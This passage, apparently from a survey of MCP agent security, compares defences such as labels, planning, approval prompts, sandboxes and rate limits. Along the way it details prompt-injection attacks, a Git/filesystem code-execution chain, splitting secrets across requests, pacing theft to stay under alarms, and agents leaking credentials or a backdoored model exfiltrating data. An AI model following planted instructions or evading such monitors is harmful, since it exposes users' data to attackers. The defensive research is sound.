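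Some tools need a check before they run because they can read and send data in a single call. One test in *APPA* includes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. If the gateway checks only the label from before the call, it permits the email and detects the confidential data only after it has been sent. APPA therefore combines that label with the one the tool is expected to add, checks the call against the combined label, and checks the actual result before the model sees it. The first check can still fail if the tool's expected label is wrong.

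Someone also has to supply the labels. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI for standard trust and sensitivity annotations, based on gaps the companies found while running MCP in production. The protocol's documentation lists the proposal as a draft under discussion. Standard labels would help honest servers, but a hostile server could mark its own output as trusted. The host should therefore decide how far to trust each server and use a server's own labels only to make the treatment stricter.

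### Planning before reading

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write its whole plan before it reads any tool results. In the sales office, the planning model would see the salesperson's request and the list of tools, and plan to look up Harlow, fetch the website, extract the address and email the contact. A program checks the labels along the plan, then carries it out exactly as written. A separate model with no access to tools reads the page and extracts the address, so the hostile paragraph cannot add eight lookups.

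A fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice containing an attacker's bank account. The user asked the assistant to pay the invoice, so the plan is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. Labels can prevent this because anything the separate model extracts from an untrusted invoice is also labeled untrusted, and the payment tool can reject it.

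SPA also keeps results from earlier requests out of the planner's context. The planner receives only a description of each stored result and a reference to it, and the program retrieves the contents when it runs the plan. In the sales office, the database server could similarly return a state handle instead of fifty records, so the model could pass the results on without reading them.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions that Shavit also used. Without label checks, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks when nobody attacked, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With label checks, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but SPA completed only 29.0% of tasks. The checks stopped only four more attacks, all in the banking tasks, and reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. Most of that drop came from legitimate plans that used outside information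 in an action requiring trusted input.

The researchers suggest that setting separate requirements for each argument could recover some of that work. The sales office could require an email's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the body to quote a website. The assistant could then put Harlow's new address in the offer, but the website's content could not determine who receives it.

SPA has a stricter mode that also hides tool descriptions from the planner. The model describes the tools the task needs, and the program then looks for installed tools that match. This protects the plan from poisoned descriptions, but about three-quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and without label checks the system completed only 14.1% of tasks.

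These results don't show how much protection planning provides, because all four of the main configurations plan first. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their own tests because frontier models already resist its attacks without a defence. GPT-5.4-nano is a smaller model, so planning may have helped, but some of the near-zero attack rate may be due to weak attacks.

### Asking the user when a rule blocks a call

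If the host asked the salesperson for permission every time data was to pass from one server to another, the salesperson would probably start approving the prompts without reading them. Someone who sends forty customer emails a day would answer forty prompts, nearly all of them about legitimate messages. Kravchenko and colleagues cite this approval fatigue as a reason not to require approval for everything.

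With labels, the host can ask the user for approval only when a call breaks a rule, and it can explain why. A useful prompt for the sales office would show the outside address, the eight customers and a warning that the model had just read an untrusted page. The salesperson would be much more likely to notice the theft than with a prompt that asked only whether the assistant may send an email.

In APPA, an approval covers one exact call, including its arguments. It leaves the label unchanged, so the next email to the same address needs its own approval. This avoids the weakness Dongol described, in which an injected message uses up the user's approval for a different message. The approval can come from a person, a fixed rule or another model. A model may approve the wrong call, but the policy sets in advance what it is allowed to approve.

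APPA can also suggest other ways past a block, such as completing a required earlier step or removing the sensitive part of a message. The researchers tested these options on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks that they wrote. APPA completed between 87% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded. Permissive versions completed only slightly more, 90.0% to 92.5%, and 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Without the suggested remedies, one model's version of APPA completed only 35.0% of tasks.

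The researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs, including those on a second benchmark, where APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. APPA did far better than FIDES, an earlier information-flow system, but the researchers configured FIDES themselves and say that their policies for it did not encode several of Bench-Corp's rules. The corresponding author lists an address at Archestra, a company. An independent test with attackers who know APPA's policies would be more persuasive. It should also include real users, because the researchers leave approval fatigue to future work.

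### Structured results in place of free text

A host can also restrict the form of a message so that it has less room for an instruction. In APPA, the assistant can start a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation in which it reads an untrusted page. Before the branch reads anything, the assistant fixes the form of the answer in the main conversation. The branch may return a yes or no, a number within set limits, an item from a fixed list or a value in a strict format, but no free text. The host then discards the branch.

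In one of the researchers' examples, a support assistant reads a public bug report. The branch returns a ticket number, a severity from a fixed list and a component name from another list. A paragraph telling the model to email the customer database doesn't fit any of those fields.

Harlow's address would be harder, because street names are free text. The branch could return whether the address on the page differs from the one on file, along with a postcode in the standard format. The office could then look up the rest of the address in a postal directory. In the ablation test, APPA without branches completed 56.5% of Bench-Corp tasks.

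The fixed form restricts the format of an answer but does not ensure that it is true. A hostile page can cause the branch to return a valid postcode for the wrong town. A fixed list also leaks a little information. A field with k possible values can carry up to log₂ k bits per answer, so a severity field with four levels can carry two. That is far too little to copy a customer list in one answer, but repeated requests could leak more, so the branch's output still needs a confidentiality label.

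MCP tools can already return structured data as well as plain text, but structure alone doesn't keep instructions out, because a field labelled "address" may accept any string. A gateway can't solve the whole problem either, because the host has to keep the branch's conversation out of the main context.

### Why one team's tags failed

Krakauer and Schaad describe a company that tried to separate data from instructions inside an MCP server that gave assistants access to a managed file-transfer system. The team wrapped content in markers that showed where it came from. The markers were built on UUIDs, long identifiers that are practically impossible to guess. An attacker who can't guess the marker can't forge the end of the untrusted section and make the text after it appear to come from the developer.

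The attempt failed because the MCP specification provides no way to carry or recognise such boundaries. Once the tagged text reached the context window, the tags were ordinary text that the model could ignore, and the host had no rule for treating the wrapped content differently. Krakauer and Schaad say the control was sound but the protocol did not support it.

This evidence is weak because Krakauer and Schaad give the attempt only a short paragraph, without attack rates or a description of the tests, and one case cannot show how often models ignore such markers. They also acknowledge that their role as participant-observers may have biased their account. The same team did not carry out a plan to mask sensitive fields because masking would have made the product less useful.

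Krakauer and Schaad conclude that no server or gateway can restore the boundary once content has entered the model's reasoning. That seems right if the model itself has to make the distinction, but a program outside the model can still refuse the resulting call, which is how APPA works. Krakauer and Schaad did not study the host and client, where several of the remedies in this section would run.

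Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* about personal assistants that receive requests from outsiders. If the model has to decide whether a privacy rule applies, an outsider can word a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as a privacy question. Their defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and checks every call that writes or shares data, whatever the model thinks the call is for. It still uses a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but that model does not see the outsider's conversation.

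In the tests, FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. Another test used a real assistant connected to Gmail and Notion through MCP, with an attack that infers which records are genuine from those the assistant declines to delete. FlowSeal reduced leakage to zero, from 34.7% under an earlier defence. These results support enforcing rules outside the model, but the tests excluded prompt injection and compromised tools, so they do not show that FlowSeal would have saved the sales office's eight records.

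### Finding unsafe flows in server code

Developers can also look for dangerous flows before anyone connects a server. Data-flow analysis examines a program without running it and traces where a value can travel. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, which traces flows in both directions, from a tool's arguments to a sensitive operation, such as a system command, and from outside content or private data to the result that the server returns.

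A vulnerability in a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs containers, shows why the messages a server sends back matter. The server returned log entries from a running program, so an attacker who could write to the log could insert text that influenced the assistant's next tool call.

MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark. Hou and colleagues then ran it on 15,452 server repositories and manually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, about 0.6% of the repositories. The true share is probably higher, because the tool can miss flaws and the researchers excluded deliberately malicious servers.

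*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which describes a similar analysis, explains why checking the form of an argument is not enough. A malicious prompt can steer the model into calling a tool with arguments that have the correct type but cause harm when the server uses them. The Apache Doris flaw was of this kind.

These tools help with flaws that a developer can repair. The sales office's web-fetching server has to return outside text, and the email server has to send messages to outsiders. An analyser can identify both flows, but removing either would stop that server from doing its job. The theft comes from combining the two flows, which happens in the host.

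### Malicious code that sends no messages

Supporters of process isolation can accept all of this and still argue that the sandbox is necessary, because hostile code can do damage without sending any messages for the controls to act on. Zhao and colleagues include malicious code that runs when the server starts, before the model has called any tools. If that code steals saved passwords, no label changes, because the passwords never enter the context window.

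A server's author can also weaken the sandbox through the installation instructions. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the suggested launch command starts the server in a Docker container but gives it access to the computer's entire file system. A user who copies the command may think the server is isolated when it can read everything. Many hosts then start the server every time they open, without asking. The office should therefore write the container's settings itself.

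Message controls also need isolation to protect the program that enforces them. *APPA* treats the checking program and its policies as trusted, and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* assumes that nothing interferes with the defence. If the gateway and the web-fetching server both run under the salesperson's account, the hostile server may be able to edit the policy file and add the attacker's address to the list of permitted recipients. The gateway needs a separate account or container, with its policy stored where no server can write to it.

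## Whether attacks still spread between isolated servers, and what stopping them costs

If each server runs in its own process, how often can a hostile server still make the others do harm? If the host restricts what passes between servers, how much ordinary work does it also block?

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure both the spread of attacks between servers and the overhead of stopping them, using five MCP servers. Four handled files, a database, Slack messages and code changes tracked in Git. The researchers wrote the fifth, an adversarial server. They ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Of these, 398 came from AgentDojo and 312 from InjecAgent, both benchmarks of planted instructions. The other 137 targeted features of MCP. The attacker controlled one server and could plant text in pages and documents that the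 servers fetched, but could not alter the model or the host.

For attacks that crossed from one server to another, the researchers compared three policies:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| None allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Even in the first row the servers were separate programs, and most of the attacks worked anyway.

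Asking the user cut attack success by 29.6 percentage points and task completion by 6.8. Forbidding all flow cut attack success by another 23.0 points and task completion by another 25.6.

Whether that second step is worth taking depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker interferes with one task in 1,000, asking the user would cause about 230 tasks to fail for each attack prevented. Going further and forbidding all flow would cause about 1,100 additional failures for each additional attack prevented. Few offices would accept that for routine work, though one that handles medical records might.

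How much a ban on flow between servers would limit an assistant also depends on the task. The ban would block the Harlow request every time, because that request needs three servers, but it would hardly affect an assistant that only answers questions from one database.

### How far one hostile server reaches

Maloyan and Namiot also varied the number of connected servers and recorded how often the attack compromised the operations of additional servers. With two servers, this happened in 34.2% of cases. If each further server independently had the same chance of falling, the rate with n servers would be

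1 − (1 − 0.342)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Connected servers | Measured spread | Spread if each server fell independently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 56.7% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 81.3% |

The measured spread grows more slowly than it would if each server were compromised independently. The implied chance of compromise for each extra server falls from 34% to 31% and then 28%, so there is no sign here that each compromised server makes the next one easier to take over. One likely reason for the slower growth is that all the servers depend on the same model, so if it ignores a planted instruction, every server is protected. The servers added later may also have been less useful to the attacker. The study doesn't report which servers were connected at each step, so its figures can't be used to separate these explanations.

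Owners can reduce the spread by connecting fewer servers. Going from five servers to two more than halved it, with no downside if the task didn't need the other three.

Telling the models never to pass data between servers without the user's explicit confirmation was much less effective, and cross-server attacks still succeeded 47.2% of the time.

### Reasons to doubt the exact figures

These results come from one preprint, and newer models have replaced all three that it tested. Maloyan and Namiot give no margins of error and don't say how many scenarios each row is based on. They also analysed the protocol as it stood in December 2024. The attacks that succeeded most often (67.2%) used sampling, which the July 2026 revision deprecated.

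One comparison in the paper is hard to explain. When the researchers gave the models the same tools as ordinary functions, without MCP, only 19.7% of the cross-server attacks succeeded, against 61.3% with MCP. They attribute the gap to MCP's lack of boundaries between servers. But directly connected functions have no such boundaries either, and the researchers say they kept the tools, the planted text and the prompting the same. The model should therefore have read much the same words in both conditions. Something else may have differed, and until somebody finds out what, the 61.3% is shakier than it looks. (The abstract also puts MCP's effect at 23–41%, while the results table starts at 16.6 points.)

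Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, a protocol extension that signs messages and limits flow between servers, and they credit it with reducing cross-server attacks to 8.7%. That is the paper's figure for forbidding all flow. By default, AttestMCP asks the user instead, and the paper's figure for that setting is 31.7%. The 8.7% and the 87.4% task completion come from different settings, so on the paper's numbers an owner can't have both.

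"Isolation" in this study also means restricting messages. Maloyan and Namiot never put a server in a container or removed its access to files, so their results don't measure how much a sandbox helps.

### What newer models do

Current models follow planted instructions much less often, at least in the tests their makers publish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, through MCP tools that control a web browser. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data.

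With no permission checks, an average of 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, which would be two in 2,160 attempts if three models each faced the full set. None succeeded in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action and a scan looks for planted instructions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with its automatic reviewer.

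These figures can't replace the 61.3%. The attacks arrived in web content, so the testers did not test a hostile server that can rewrite its own tool descriptions, nor did they count how many other servers an attack reached. They also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to each target, as a determined attacker would. Still, the gap between 0.09% and 19.03% suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the restriction on flow.

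Data can also cross between servers without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary tasks with eight MCP servers and hid recognisable fake credentials in the files, databases and web pages. They then searched the models' later tool calls for those strings. In tasks that did not require copying a secret, such as writing a summary or a script, the share of cases in which a model copied one across a boundary ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7.

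Some of these boundaries separate two folders or two tools, so not every case involves a second server. Leak rates varied greatly by route. Counting all tasks, GPT-5.4 leaked in 74.4% of those that moved data from a browser to local storage and in none of those where it only worked near a secret. An attacker may therefore not need to persuade the model to collect a password, because the model sometimes leaves one where a hostile server can read it.

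Li and colleagues also tested written rules and got better results than Maloyan and Namiot. A brief reminder about privacy did little or nothing. Detailed instructions with examples of safe output reduced GPT-5.4's avoidable leaks from 13.9% to 0.3%, and it still completed 80.5% of its tasks, about the same as before. The same instructions worked less well for two other models. On a smaller set of tasks, total leaks fell from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. A careful prompt is therefore worth writing, but these tests did not include text arguing against the instructions, as an attacker's page would.

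### Users who approve everything

In the middle row of their table, Maloyan and Namiot assume a careful user. They acknowledge this assumption and suggest that people may click "Allow" out of habit.

Users tend to approve permission prompts even when the command is dangerous. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming assistant, approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably harmless. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

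Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, since the environment was the same at the start.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reported more attentive reviewers. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests from an assistant. In a typical scenario, the user asks the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted note leads it to copy the raw invoices into the attachment. The final request looks innocent because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

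| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

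Most of the improvement came from showing people the history at all. Rearranging it may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure.

With the plainest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. The difference is probably due to how often unsafe requests appeared. Half the requests that Hossain and colleagues showed the volunteers were malicious, and judging them was the volunteers' only task. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, which is much closer to the salesperson's situation.

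For a rough estimate of the effect on the middle row, suppose the 31.7% comes from a user who refuses every malicious request that a prompt can reveal, and that approving them all would bring back the 61.3%. A user who refuses 13.6% of them would then face an attack success rate of about 57%. With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the rate would be about 39%. Neither number is a forecast, because these studies used different attacks and different people. But if an owner installs approval prompts and leaves the salesperson to click through forty a day, the prompts are likely to give little of the protection they could while still causing most of the interruption.

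Users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, sometimes because it showed a command such as "python3 setup.py" but not what the script would do. The study covers only reported problems, so it can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

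With a sandbox, users can see fewer approval prompts, because actions that can't reach anything valuable don't need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly objects that each new capability needs configuring. In AgentBound's security tests, one tester granted the permissions for every server. A hurried user who grants access to the whole home directory would have a much weaker sandbox, so approval fatigue can undermine process isolation as well.

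### Blocking the dangerous flows and leaving the rest

Banning all flow is disruptive because most of what it blocks is legitimate. Controls that track where data came from, as APPA's labels do, could block much less.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor of this kind. It tracks which files and records went into each new file, and compares each outgoing action with the user's original instruction. When they let it block actions by itself, one model's unsafe actions fell from 52 in 120 attacked runs to 6. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 in 120 to 100, a loss of about three percentage points, compared with 32 for Maloyan and Namiot's ban on flow.

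The comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's performance. The models were small, with about eight billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves from 24 templates. A more serious problem for MCP is that the monitor needs a complete and accurate record of what every tool did. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor caught fewer violations, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7% because it blocked whatever it couldn't trace. A remote MCP server shows the host little beyond its replies, and a hostile server has an incentive to omit information.

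Li and colleagues got a weaker result with a simpler guard that blocked attempts to write known secrets to a new place. On the browser route with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, leaks fell from 79.5% to 51.3% of runs. Task success barely changed, but 39 pairs of runs could be too few to detect a sizeable drop. The test covered only one guard, one route and one model, so it is weak evidence on both leaks and task success. Together, the two studies suggest that selective blocking can interfere with tasks far less than separation does, and that its protection depends on how much the program can inspect.

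### The chain between the Git and filesystem servers

Researchers have also combined two real servers in a more serious attack than either allowed alone. In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, Cyata, which sells security for AI agents, describes flaws it found in Anthropic's reference Git server.

The owner could configure the server with a single repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. The server never checked the path in each call against that setting, so it would open any repository on the machine. A second flaw, CVE-2025-68143, let the server turn any folder it could reach into a new repository. A third flaw let an attacker overwrite files through Git's comparison command.

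The Git server could not write an arbitrary file, though, and for that the attack used Anthropic's filesystem server:

1. A web page or project file contains planted instructions, and the model follows them.
2. The model asks the Git server to create a repository in a folder where the filesystem server may write.
3. The model asks the filesystem server to write a Git settings file there. The settings tell Git to run a certain command whenever somebody adds a file.
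4. The filesystem server also writes a script containing the attacker's code.
5. The model asks the Git server to add a file, and Git runs the script.

The memory boundary between the two processes held, but the attack worked without crossing it. The path check inside the Git server failed, and so did the separation of files, since one server wrote settings that the other applied. Nothing restricted the messages either, so the model could pass the attacker's plan from one server to the next.

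Cyata demonstrated the chain but did not report that anyone had used it. Cyata first reported the path flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic's programme marked the report as informative the next day. The programme reopened the case after a second report showed that an attacker could run code. Ratings that consider each flaw alone can understate the danger of a chain. *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates that flaw as medium. The Hacker News (2026) gives the unchecked repository setting 6.3 out of 10 on the same scale.

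The repair had few drawbacks. The maintainers removed the tool that creates repositories, because the server was meant for existing ones, and fixed the other two flaws in later versions.

A sandbox would have limited the damage but might not have stopped the attack. If the Git server's container held only one project folder, the server could not have opened the user's saved keys. But a programming assistant normally needs both servers to work on the same project, so the filesystem server could still write harmful settings into that project's existing repository, and Git would run the attacker's code inside the container. That code could reach only what the container could, which is much less than the user's whole account. To stop the attack from passing between the servers, the owner would have to block the filesystem server from writing to Git's settings folder.

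Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tested a sandbox against another flaw in the same Git server, CVE-2026-27735. The flaw let an attacker read a file outside the repository by asking the server to add it and then display the changes. The server returned a planted credential when it ran without the sandbox. When the test was repeated in the sandbox, the operating system refused access to the file, and adding an ordinary file still worked.

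Huang and colleagues confirmed 150 such cases across many MCP servers. They counted a case as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped it and the normal call still worked, so containing all 150 does not amount to a 100% success rate. They also assumed that the model would make the harmful call, and they did not search systematically for chains across tools. Their results are good evidence that a narrow file policy can still allow useful work, but do not show how often attacks would get around the policy through a second server.

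### The request-forgery flaw of October 2026

A server can also reach systems that the attacker can't. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found the same mistake in servers from five organisations. Each server accepted a web address, or part of one, from the assistant and sent a request without properly checking where it led. Whoever influences the assistant can therefore direct the server to internal systems, an attack called server-side request forgery.

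In the sales office, a non-malicious web-fetching server with this flaw might read a page with instructions for the assistant to open an address on the office's internal network. The server would fetch that address and put the result in the context window. If another MCP server on the network accepts requests without a login, the attacker may be able to reach that server too.

Google's flaw, CVE-2026-14540, was in its MCP Toolbox for Databases and has a severity score of 8.0. The server followed redirects without restriction and did not check the IP address a hostname resolved to. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and a guard against hostnames that switch to an internal address after the check. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content, and while one checked destinations against a list, the other fetched from any address.

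As in the Git case, the memory boundary held, but the attack didn't need to cross it. The network boundary failed because the server's own connection could reach the internal network. An ordinary container would probably not have stopped the request, but one that blocks internal addresses would have. A message control might have refused an address that came from an untrusted page, but it would also have refused many ordinary links.

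Mohiuddin argues that the repeated mistake proves a structural problem, which he says he predicted in May. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from that month, describes attackers who enter through one agent protocol and use it to gain powers available only through another. Five unrelated teams made the same error, which suggests that MCP makes it easy to make but doesn't show that attackers move between protocols. Nobody can say how common the flaw is without knowing how many servers he examined. He also told readers of Stanciuc's outlet about open findings in five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims.

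### An experiment that would separate the two defences

None of these studies varies both defences. Maloyan and Namiot changed the flow of messages but left the servers unsandboxed, while Bühler et al. and Huang et al. only added sandboxes. The studies also used different attacks, so subtracting one result from another would not give a meaningful comparison.

A better experiment would run the same attacks and the same ordinary tasks under every combination. Each server would run either with the user's full rights or in a sandbox with a fixed policy. Separately, the host would allow all flow between servers, ask the user, track and block particular flows, or forbid flow entirely. That makes eight settings. The attacks should include some that ought to defeat each defence alone:

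| Attack | Expected effect of the sandbox alone | Expected effect of flow control alone |
|---|---|---|
| A server reads a saved password and sends it out | Stops it | None |
| A web page gets customer records emailed to a stranger | None | Stops it |
| The Git and filesystem servers run planted code | Limits what the code can reach | Stops it if the host restricts the file writes |
| A server fetches an internal address | Stops it if the policy blocks internal addresses | Stops it if the host rejects addresses from untrusted text |

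The last two rows matter most because the two defences might overlap there or cover each other's gaps. If adding flow control to a sandbox barely reduces the damage from such chains, an office could leave it out and avoid many of the lost tasks. If it reduces the damage sharply, the office needs both.

The researchers would have to run each attack in two ways. In one, an attacker who knows the defences tries to persuade a current model to make harmful calls. In the other, a script makes those calls as though the model had already given in. Testing containment through persuasion alone would be slow, because low success rates take many attempts to compare. By ordinary statistical standards, distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one takes about 290 independent attempts in each setting, while distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. The scripted version would measure what each boundary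 stops even if the model almost never gives in.

Testing the settings that ask the user requires real people doing their own work over days, with perhaps one malicious request among several hundred. The researchers should also count the ordinary tasks that fail or that people abandon, and the participants who have turned the prompts off by the end.

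## Whether an attack can succeed below the limits

Whether an attack can succeed below a rate limit depends mostly on how many calls it needs. Some attacks need very few, and a limit of ten calls a minute does not stop an attack that needs only one. The limit slows an attack that needs thousands of calls, but this helps only if somebody notices before the attack finishes.

### Harms that need one call

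Suppose the sales assistant has read a file that contains a 32-byte encryption key. The key is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, shorter than many web addresses, so the model can send it out in a single call. Deleting the customer database also takes one call, so a limit of one call a day would still allow either attack.

An attacker can take much more than a key this way. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a malicious tool whose name and description lead the agent to choose it and pass the contents of its context window to the tool. In the sales office, that could include every customer record the model looked up during the conversation. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses or what the victim will ask.

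In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared stealing a secret key in one request with stealing it in several. They planted instructions in web pages that told an assistant to send the key to the attacker's address. When the instructions asked for the whole key at once, a request reached the attacker in 238 of 240 runs. When they asked for it in four fragments, at least one request arrived in 185 of 240 runs, and all four may have arrived in fewer. A program that checks each request separately would treat a four-character fragment as harmless, but the longer instructions for splitting the key gave the model more chances to make a mistake.

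The test favoured the attacker because the model was small, with about seven billion parameters, and the researchers put the secret in plain view with almost no safety instructions. The comparison between the two methods is therefore more useful than the success rates. In a related result, Lan and colleagues report that splitting made the secret 73% less likely to appear in the first request. This result is doubtful because their figure for the first three requests is lower than their figure for the first alone, which is impossible under their definition.

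A list of permitted domains blocked every attempt in the 30 runs that tested it, though the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still route data through a permitted site. When a theft needs only one request, restricting where requests can go is far more useful than limiting how many are sent.

### Copying a database slowly

Stealing data in bulk takes many calls. Suppose the company with 20 servers has 100,000 customer records and each search returns 50. Copying all the records would take 2,000 calls, or about 3.3 hours at the limit of 10 calls a minute.

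The cumulative-sum alarm described earlier would fire after about five minutes at that rate. If it also disconnected the server, the attacker would get about 2,500 records. A careful attacker would go slower, for example by adding only two calls a minute to the four the server normally receives. The average of six is below the seven the alarm allows for, so the alarm's running total tends to fall back to zero. The theft then takes 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

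Even at this pace, a chance run of busy minutes in ordinary traffic would probably set off the alarm at some point during the 17 hours. Adding only one call a minute makes an alarm unlikely but doubles the time the attack takes.

| Calls the attacker adds each minute | Time to copy everything | Records gone after one hour | Records gone after eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 hours | 30,000 | 100,000 |
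| 2 | 16.7 hours | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| 1 | 33.3 hours | 3,000 | 24,000 |

These figures leave out the small initial burst that a full token bucket allows. If somebody reviews the log every hour, slowing the attacker from ten calls a minute to two prevents the theft of 24,000 records. But the limit only delays the theft if nobody checks the log between Friday evening and Monday morning, because that is enough time for the attacker to get every record at any of the three speeds.

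The table also assumes that all records are worth the same. If the search tool can sort customers by revenue, a thief who wants the hundred largest needs two calls.

Slow theft is difficult in practice because the attacker has to keep the model working at it. One planted paragraph may not sustain 2,000 searches, and the salesperson may close the conversation. An attacker who controls a server can renew the instructions with each reply. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the model sends data out in requests that look like ordinary web lookups and the attacker's server replies with prompts for the next round. That attack relies on a model with a hidden malicious behaviour trained into it, so it is weaker evidence about how a model without that training would respond to a hostile page.

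### Spreading the calls over several servers

An attacker can also stay below each server's limit by using several servers at once. Suppose server i has a bucket of Bᵢ calls and a refill rate of rᵢ. By the single-server bound, it accepts at most Bᵢ + rᵢT calls in an interval of length T. Adding the bounds for all the servers gives

N ≤ ΣBᵢ + TΣrᵢ.

If each call to server i returns at most vᵢ records, the total number of records is at most

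Σvᵢ(Bᵢ + rᵢT).

For a half-hour attack on three servers that hold customer data, the sum might look like this:

| Server | Bucket | Refill per minute | Records per call | Most calls | Most records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | 10 | 10 | 50 | 310 | 15,500 |
| Invoicing | 10 | 5 | 20 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Support desk | 5 | 4 | 10 | 125 | 1,250 |
| All three | 25 | 19 | | 595 | 19,950 |

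Some customers will appear in more than one system, so the number of people affected may be lower. The company may have set each of these limits sensibly without working out the total.

An overall limit on calls reduces the number of calls more than the number of records an attacker can obtain, because the attacker first gives up the calls that return the fewest records. Suppose the company adds a shared bucket of 20 calls that refills at 10 a minute. The attacker can now make at most 320 calls in half an hour instead of 595, a reduction of 46%. But 310 of them can go to the customer database and the other ten to invoicing, which yields 15,700 records, only 21% fewer than before. A shared limit on records would work much better.

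Spreading the calls also makes them harder to detect. If an attacker adds two calls a minute to each of five servers that normally receive four, every server's average stays below its alarm's allowance. One of the five alarms might go off by chance, but that could easily take an hour or two.

Across all five servers, though, calls rise from 20 a minute to 30. A cumulative-sum alarm on the combined count, with an allowance of 25 and an alarm level of 36, would detect the rise in about eight minutes. If calls arrive independently, the bound used for the single-server alarm gives about the same false-alarm rate here. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend that defenders examine related requests together to catch a secret sent out in fragments.

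### Budgets for bytes, records, money and irreversible actions

Calls are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of harm because a single payment call can send $20 or $50,000. An owner who wants to limit a particular loss has to count something close to it, such as the total amount paid.

| Loss to limit | What to count | Why a call limit falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Records returned | One search may return one record or fifty |
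| Data sent to outsiders | Bytes in outgoing requests and messages | One message can carry a whole file |
| Fraudulent payments | Total amount, and amount per recipient | One payment can empty an account |
| Model charges | Cost of input and output text | One long request can cost more than a hundred short ones |
| Deletion and other irreversible actions | Actions nobody has approved, with a limit of zero | The first call does the damage |

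These budgets can't replace one another. Suppose each of the company's 100,000 customer records takes up 200 bytes, for a total of 20 million bytes. If the assistant may send only 10,000 bytes a day to outside websites, copying the whole list that way would take 2,000 days. But the 32-byte key would fit into a single day's allowance 312 times, so the byte budget does not protect it.

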